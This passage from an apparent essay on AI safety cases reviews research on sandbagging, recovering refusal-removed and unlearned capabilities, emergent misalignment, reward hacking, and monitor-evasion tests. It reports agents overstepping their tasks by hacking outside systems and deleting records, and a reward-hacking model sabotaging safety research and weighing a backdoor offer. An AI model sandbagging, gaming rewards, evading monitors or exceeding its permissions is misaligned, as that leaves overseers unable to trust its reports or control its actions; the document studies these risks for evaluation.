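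The edit is simple to describe. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The average difference between the states of an honest model and a sandbagging one gives a direction, *v*, scaled to length one. The method removes whatever the current state has along that direction and writes in the honest value, *t*:

new state = h − (h · v)v + t v

As the researchers moved the value from its sandbagging level towards its honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then jumped. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about biological hazards, so an evaluator could look for such a direction with harmless material. But the evaluator first needs some honest answers from the model. In a small test where the researchers estimated the direction without using the password, the edit recovered only about 28%.

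Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found fine-tuning much less dependable. They first tested models prompted to sandbag. With four demonstrations, fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 64% on general-knowledge questions, but the standard deviation across five runs was 19 points. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 74% and the standard deviation 2 points. An evaluator who had only four demonstrations and trained once could therefore have reported a score far from the average.

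They then tried the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Their own method finds attention heads (components that carry information between words) whose links to related heads weaken during sandbagging, and trains a few new parameters there. Prefilling means writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
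|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The two papers report opposite results on whether fine-tuning works better on password-locked or circuit-broken models. In Le and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning unlocked every password-locked model but recovered at most 19% on a circuit-broken model, even though that model still performed almost normally when given the password. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models and better on the circuit-broken ones.

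The demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement. Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from a general-knowledge test and used only four in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The models and scoring also differed, and both teams were promoting a competing method. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence against thorough fine-tuning, but it is a good reason not to trust a single small run.

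A fine-tuned score is an upper bound only on what people can get from a model with that data, method and amount of training, though evaluators often treat it as a bound on what the model can do. In the table, prefilling the answer on the password-locked models took no training and beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. For the office agent, a careful tester would fine-tune on many demonstrations of actual break-ins, repeat the training several times, also try prefilling and editing the model's activations, and base the claim on the highest score from any of these.

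### Abilities that are cheap to add

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build an equally good one from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and then to improve it at biology and hacking.

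The refusals disappeared almost completely, with little loss of ability elsewhere. In biology, the model trained with a web browser on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. The released model had scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it always refused. The retrained model scored higher than human experts on those questions but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the training had mostly revealed knowledge that the model already had or could look up.

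The model's hacking hardly improved. After training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, it did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, it scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Imitating successful attempts by a stronger model, or choosing the best of several next steps, added no more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set, and that many tries would be practical mainly on a private copy of the target.

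This is real evidence of inability, because the testers tried hard to make the model succeed and had the skill and money to do it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

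The reasons for the failures give less support to the argument from weak transfer. Most had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. These working habits improved when Mehta and colleagues trained a different model on office tasks. Wallace and colleagues note that gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent, so more of it might not have helped. Still, if poor working habits prevent a model from hacking, a developer could accidentally remove that obstacle by training the model to do office work more persistently and carefully, even though 264 hacking exercises did not remove it.

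Wallace and colleagues also list ways a real attacker might do better. Their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Part of their case for release was that other open models were already about as capable in biology. That comparison is relevant to how much harm the release adds, but it can't support an inability claim. They also acknowledge that a series of releases could each add very little and together reach a dangerous level.

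An ability can also be cheap to restore after a developer has tried to remove it. Unlearning is training that aims to make a finished model forget a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a small batch of text.)

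The attacker may not even need dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit-breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of biological threats, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly stopped working. General encyclopaedia text could hardly have taught the model that much about dangerous pathogens, so the knowledge had presumably been there all along. A developer who uses circuit-breaking to suppress the office agent's hacking knowledge therefore can't assume that it will stay suppressed after harmless training. A customer who fine-tunes the agent on ten years of invoices and emails might unintentionally bring the knowledge back.

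### Keeping knowledge out from the start

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. A program flagged training documents that contained words associated with biological threats. In one version, a small AI classifier then examined the flagged documents. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

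The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed normally on others. On a version of the test where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. This version was useful because the original multiple-choice test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To teach the filtered models what they had missed, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the dangerous topics. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

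This is the best evidence available for a claim of lasting inability. The Distance premise can be true of an agent's fine-tuning but false of the underlying model. If the developer also filters the pretraining text, the premise can hold for all of the model's training.

The attack was small, however, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour, that is less than $140, several thousand times less than the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. The 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. The experiment shows that an amateur working for a weekend would probably fail, but it does not show what a well-funded laboratory could do.

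Later work has looked for ways to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) periodically adjusted models during pretraining on filtered text to make them worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, and a model of this size is tiny by current standards.

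Some evidence suggests that filtering might work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance in the filtered subject more as model size increased. The evidence from biology models is less clear. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viral genomes from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but nobody knows how good an unfiltered version would have been.

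Partially filtering pretraining data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in the pretraining of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference on biology tests. A safety case that cites filtering therefore needs to report how much of the targeted knowledge the model retained, since "we filtered the data" would also be true of gpt-oss.

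Filtering is also much less effective for an agent that can search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones. Circuit-breaking helped, because it impaired the models' use of dangerous information they had just read. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that such an attacker may gain little from the model, because they already have the information. But somebody who has a hacking manual still benefits from an agent that will read it and carry out the instructions.

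Network intrusion is also harder to filter out of training data than biology, because it overlaps with programming. A developer can remove virology papers and still sell an office agent, but an agent that writes scripts has to know how software fails. The biology results are therefore better evidence for a durable claim about an office agent's abilities in virology than for one about its abilities in network intrusion.

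### Who can train the model

How easily someone can add an ability through fine-tuning depends on their resources and their access to the model. A claim that an agent lacks an ability even after fine-tuning should therefore specify who would do the fine-tuning and how much training they could carry out.

The claim is easiest to keep true if only the developer can train the model. The developer knows what each round of training contained and can repeat the intrusion tests before releasing a new version. The main danger is the developer's commercial interest in making the agent more capable. The developer can also reverse its own data filtering. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), this would be fairly efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an adversary.

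Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The developer can then inspect the training examples, limit their number and test the result. Limiting the number of examples offers little protection if the ability is merely suppressed, because a single demonstration may release it. Inspection can also fail, since harmless text can undo unlearning. The claim therefore has to cover the models that customers produce. The developer would either repeat the intrusion tests on each customer's version or show in advance that the largest training run it permits leaves a wide safety margin.

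Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see what people do with them or recall the copies. The safety case's claim then has to hold against the best-funded attacker who might be interested. That attacker may use methods that don't exist yet, along with any tools or documents they can supply. OpenAI's worst-case training is the right kind of test for this, but its results will go out of date because training methods improve while the weights stay available. Filtering training data is more useful here than unlearning, and a safety case should state how much retraining the filtered model withstood.

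Someone who steals a model's weights can modify them as freely as someone who downloads open weights, and a thief who can rob a major AI company can probably pay for a long training run. A developer that keeps its weights private can either argue that theft is very unlikely or test the model as if the weights were public. The first option makes the safety case depend on the company's security as well as on the model's inability. If the developer chooses testing for an office agent built on a frontier model, the test should start from the most capable version a thief could take, which may well be the underlying model rather than the office agent.

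## Harm that needs little skill, and dispositions that spread

Necessity, the seventh premise of the argument from weak transfer, is that serious harm requires an ability the agent lacks. This premise fails if the agent already has enough access to cause the harm by mistake, or if its training has made it willing to misuse that access. For example, an office agent may be unable to break into a network even after a week of training on break-ins, yet have a valid login to the payroll system.

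### Harm through access

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

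DeepMind's reviewers cited these software failures against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In both cases, the harm was possible because a faulty change went straight into a powerful system and ordinary checks failed to stop it. An office agent that can change settings on every computer in a company is in a similar position.

Neither accident involved an AI agent, and two hand-picked examples don't show how often such accidents happen. The reviewers counted losses above $1 billion as severe, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that severe harm always requires stealth.

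These mistakes happened in the firms' ordinary work, whereas the argument from weak transfer concerns harm outside an agent's training domains. But an agent's permissions often extend beyond the tasks it was trained on. If a customer gives a spreadsheet agent an administrator's login because that is quicker than setting up a limited one, the agent can make mistakes in systems it was not trained on.

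For accidents of this kind, a rough estimate is:

expected serious accidents per year = actions per year × chance that an action is seriously wrong × chance that no check catches it

If the agent makes 100,000 changes a year, one in 100,000 is seriously wrong, and the checks miss one error in ten, the company should expect a serious accident about once every ten years. A more skilled agent would make fewer serious errors, so a low score in an unfamiliar domain suggests a lower risk from deliberate attacks but a higher risk of accidents. Narrow training sometimes makes agents worse at unfamiliar tasks, which can make such accidents more likely.

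A developer can make Necessity more plausible by limiting what the agent may do. If the agent can only draft payments for a person to approve, it would have to get around that restriction to move money by itself, so a claim that it cannot do so becomes relevant again. But the safety case then depends on the restriction as well as on the agent's inability to get around it, so it has to show that the restriction works and that customers will keep it in place.

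### Narrow training and unrelated behaviour

An agent that already has access to the payroll system needs no new skill to misuse it deliberately, only a change in disposition. The experiments on shopping and household chores provide little evidence about whether narrow training can cause such a change, because they measured how many tasks an agent completed. An agent could complete as many tasks as before while lying to customers more often.

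There is also reason to expect dispositions to spread more easily than skills. To become good at intrusion, a model has to learn facts and commands that spreadsheet work may never require. But a general model can already give harmful advice or delete a file, and training can make it more likely to do so without teaching it anything about the new domain.

Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Another AI model scored each answer for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how well the answer fitted with human interests. Coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

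Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the later GPT-4.1 about 50%. The rate for an open 32-billion-parameter coding model was 4.7%. Some answers suggested violence as a way to make money or advocated eradicating humanity.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, so the flawed code alone didn't explain the change. One interpretation is that a model trained to give people insecure code without warning them learns to act like the sort of assistant that would do so.

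Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence for this in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models, where one direction corresponds to a misaligned persona. Removing this direction from a model trained on harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding the direction to another model that shared only the first model's pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

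### How reliable the effect is

The headline 20% rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions behind it after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided the effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

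The training method also affects the rate of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. When they trained it through a small add-on to its weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. Adjusting all the weights is not safe in general, since it produced rates above 20% when the data was bad medical advice.

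Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the smallest average shifts. However, Qwen3.8-27B's result may be near zero because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B's average shift was 0.079, but its shift in deception was 0.425.

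Schreiber and Goldstein found stronger effects in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two results are compatible, because the largest model in the second study had 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the first all involved models with more than 200 billion. Domingues and colleagues also used many datasets besides insecure code. Averaged across their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but did increase discrimination.

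Critics have questioned what these rates measure. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological preferences 4.5%. Both are similar to the 4.0% that another team reported after training on malicious code, so a rate of around 5% isn't good evidence that malicious content caused the change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model recovered within about 40 corrective examples, and described the effect as brittle.

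These criticisms weaken the claim that narrow training produces a deeply malicious model, but they give the office agent's developer little reason to worry less. If harmless but unusual data can have a similar effect, checking the training set for malicious examples is not enough.

An experiment with tool-using models supports this concern. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that an open 70-billion-parameter model leaked information in 4.6% of attempts at a simulated office dilemma. After training on artificial records of tool use that included harmful actions, the rate rose to about 24%. Filtering the records made no meaningful difference, and even training on records generated to be benign raised it to 15.5%. The same models showed no scheming in other tests, so the change was limited to certain situations.

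### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A bad disposition may appear only in situations that resemble the training that produced it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do to dilute a bad batch of data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

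In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. A developer of an office agent would therefore need to test its behaviour in spreadsheets, forms and company emails as well as in ordinary conversation.

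### Cheating in realistic training

The insecure code was a deliberately bad training set. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research published a study of reward hacking in a setting closer to how companies train agents. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail.

Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to cheating. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model learned to cheat throughout, and also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues. In one test, hackers offered to free it from its restrictions if it planted a backdoor in a system. It refused,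 but in its written reasoning it described the offer as a possible opportunity and judged the risk of being caught to be too high.

The Decoder reports that further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave in programming tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. This suggests that the broader misalignment came less from the cheating itself than from what the cheating implied about the model's character.

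Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and runs in which it never learned to do so showed no such rise. (Another team found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.)

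Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Developers who ask a model about its values before deployment may therefore learn little about how later training will change its behaviour.

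Both studies made cheating easier than a careful developer would. Researchers told the models about the available tricks, and the replication used tasks designed to reward those tricks. The results show that a developer needs to know whether an agent earned its reward by reconciling the accounts or by deleting the rows that didn't match, but they don't show that training on ordinary office work makes agents malicious.

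### Good dispositions also spread imperfectly

If bad dispositions can spread beyond their training, good ones might too. Researchers have tried to instil one such disposition, risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Researchers hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion.

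The target that researchers use is a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money *x*:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this function, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. An even chance of $100 is worth about as much as a certain $38, so the agent takes a certain $40 instead. The aim is to make the agent cautious without making it refuse every good bet, so it would still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

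Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, but it would matter most when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on low-stakes choices and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on worked examples. Training it to prefer one answer over another gave 52%, and directly altering its internal activity gave 39%.

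This transfer is much wider than most of the skill experiments found, but it is not enough for a safeguard. If an AI cooperated with 70% probability in each of ten independent choices, it would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model might act differently if it could actually get the money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe.

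In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to adopt risk aversion as part of their character, using a written description and open-ended situations. When they changed the form of the choices, for example by requiring a tool call instead of an answer, the best versions of two Qwen models averaged 0.90 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 means always making the intended choice. Models trained directly on gambles scored between 0.46 and 0.57. On two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better. The new training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

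Risk attitudes can vary with the stakes even without this training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious as the stakes rose. They would give up about 5% of a gamble's average payout to avoid risk when that payout was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. A company that tests an agent with a small budget before giving it a large one therefore can't assume that the agent's attitude to risk will stay the same.

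### Agents that went beyond their task in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website about public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Officials said it was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

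The Australian government made the breach public in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The agent's move from research to intrusion shows that a harmless assignment is poor evidence about which domains an agent will enter, though the nature of the task doesn't explain why the agent made that move. The agent evidently had the skill to break in, so the incident is not a case of harm without ability.

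More is known about the causes of four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a security company's database.

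Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, and in some cases the models tried to stop.

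These hacking tests ran with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models had also been told to attack something, so their hacking skills did not have to transfer from harmless work. Their choice of target, however, went beyond the task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe, partly because the company had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

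## Inability arguments in safety case templates and outside reviews

A gap like the test that Anthropic never ran is easier to find in advance if the developer has written down how its results support its safety claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument about hacking. It is the full version of the inability template that the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 14 November 2024. Its authors, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote about a hypothetical system and call the template a proof of concept.

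Inability arguments in safety case templates use two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check, so a result on one set of tasks can count as evidence about another. For example, a developer can't directly show that a system is bad at finding flaws in real software, so it shows that the system failed a set of flaw-finding exercises. Each substitution needs a supporting claim, in this case that the exercises represent the real task well enough.

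### From the top claim to the test results

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't quantify "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm. They split the claim between conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. A developer can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so for these it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a way to take the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters at this point: harm might happen faster than anyone could respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw their own products.

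For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks to attack critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply, by finding and exploiting software flaws. The risk is unacceptable if the AI system would raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to examine at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that if a system can't help with basic attacks, it probably can't help with advanced ones either.

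The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, with one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The developer also needs to find out what non-experts and apprentices score without the AI system, ideally by asking both groups to try the challenges with only internet search.

The system might take the tests alone or with hints from a tester, or the testers might measure how much better people do with its help. The developer has to argue that a low score reflects low ability rather than weak elicitation or sandbagging. How hard the testers must work to draw out the system's abilities depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for a novice, but for a well-funded state the testers need the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and should keep improving them until further work brings little gain.

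The argument extends a result from one set of tasks or people to another at four points:

| Step | What the testers observe | What the developer infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risk models | The system can't help with the easiest attacks | It can't help with harder ones | Harder attacks require at least the same abilities |
| Choosing proxy tasks | The system fails capture-the-flag challenges | It can't help attack real infrastructure | The challenges predict success in real attacks |
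| Setting the pass mark | Volunteers get certain scores | Real attackers would get similar scores | Volunteers have similar skill, motivation and constraints |
| Elicitation | The testers reach a certain best score | Attackers couldn't do much better | The testers' methods and data are about as good as the attackers' |

All four inferences stay within hacking. The modest version of the argument from weak transfer would add a fifth. The developer of the office agent would replace the claim "this agent can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice" with "the underlying model couldn't do so when we tested it". To support this, the developer would claim that office training added less skill than the remaining safety margin. A reviewer would then know to ask for the training record and the transfer measurements.

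The template does not support the bolder version of the argument, which replaces hacking tests entirely with results from shopping and household chores. Goemans and colleagues require evidence that the proxy tasks predict real hacking skill, and nobody has shown that scores on household chores predict it.

The template relies on skill at one kind of task predicting skill at another, while the argument from weak transfer relies on training on one kind of task doing little to improve skill at another. These can both be true, since scores on different tasks rise together across models even where training transfers weakly. But a developer who uses both arguments also has to explain why capture-the-flag challenges are similar enough to real intrusion for the template to apply, and why office work is different enough from it for the weak-transfer argument to apply.

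A model's failure at easy attacks is weaker evidence than it seems that the model would fail at harder ones. If it fails easy tasks because of poor working habits, as gpt-oss-120b often did, fixing those habits could raise its scores on both easy and hard challenges.

Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on. Scores on separate tasks might not show what the system can do by combining skills. A state might fine-tune the system on a private database of software flaws that the testers don't have. To address gaps in elicitation, they mainly propose a threshold cautious enough that a moderate improvement after the test would not make the system dangerous.

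In 2024, they thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag, and they relied mainly on fine-tuning to rule it out. The experiments with password-locked models support using fine-tuning this way only if testers do it thoroughly.

### How strong an inability argument can be

The procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, which uses a red team, proxy tasks and fine-tuning, has much the same requirements. They also require the red team to be about as good as the users and the AI system at thinking of ways to cause harm. They consider this hard to show, partly because no red team will find the best scaffold for every task. A developer could argue that later scaffolds will bring only small gains, or could promise to track progress and reassess. The promise looks like the better choice because an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best kernel speedup.

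Clymer and colleagues rate their example arguments on practicality, maximum strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems. They give control arguments a strong rating for maximum strength because developers can show a wide margin of error, and they say inability arguments share this advantage. Their example is GPT-4, which in 2024 seemed far from able to copy its own weights out of its developer's systems. They give one family of trustworthiness arguments only a moderate rating for strength because it depends on listing every way the system might go wrong.

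The strength of an inability argument therefore depends on the margin, which shrinks as systems improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about AI systems that manipulate people, predicts that future systems will probably become too capable for inability arguments. Control arguments are also likely to fail eventually, once systems are roughly as capable as the human experts who test them.

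Inability claims would still be useful within other arguments. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse would also have to show that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A claim such as "office training did not teach the agent to disable its monitor" could therefore be useful even in a safety case for a model that can already hack.

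### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, published in 2025, applies the method to a real model. By scheming, DeepMind means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. The argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
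3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness here means knowing relevant facts about language models and how companies deploy them, being able to use those facts, and seeking out more. DeepMind tested stealth with five sets of tasks and situational awareness with eleven. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the traces.

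*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, describes an independent attempt to find weaknesses in this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the argument's top claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper. Some had never worked on a safety case before.

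The reviewers praised DeepMind for making a clear inability claim, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned. They also praised its tests, which they found thoughtful and which DeepMind had released for others to use. They thought the case was more open than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model about the structure of its argument, its reliance on tests and some of its weaknesses.

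### Three questions about the evidence

The reviewers judged each piece of evidence by whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. A model's failure to hide its tracks is informative, because a stealthy model would probably have succeeded. A model's failure to notice that it must edit a settings file is much weaker evidence that it lacks awareness of its situation, because an aware model would also fail if it was clumsy with files or gave up too soon.

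They applied this reasoning to three questions:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tasks measure the ability that matters?
- **Performance:** did the model clearly do badly on them?
- **Transfer:** do the results also hold for the model in deployment?

Transfer in this sense concerns how far a test result applies, and not how far training in one domain improves performance in another.

The answers were similar for stealth and situational awareness. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked each ability on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

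Most of the evidence came from two of the five stealth tests. One tested whether the model could hide traces, and the other whether it could get forbidden content past a monitoring program. A long strategic task was less informative, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers thought the other two tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, models succeeded in secretly steering people towards bad decisions between 35% and 56% of the time.

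Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it could finish its task only by changing a configuration file, and the reviewers counted the whole set as about three distinct tests. Nearly all the tests were also limited to a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of work with a permanent memory.

The reviewers give no numbers for these judgements, which they call highly subjective, and another team might have chosen "moderate" where they chose "weak". Still, the result counts against the argument from weak transfer. DeepMind designed its tests to measure the dangerous abilities directly, yet the tests provided little evidence about deployment. Measurements of shopping and household chores are less directly related to those abilities, so they need a much wider safety margin to support the same claim.

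### The main defeaters

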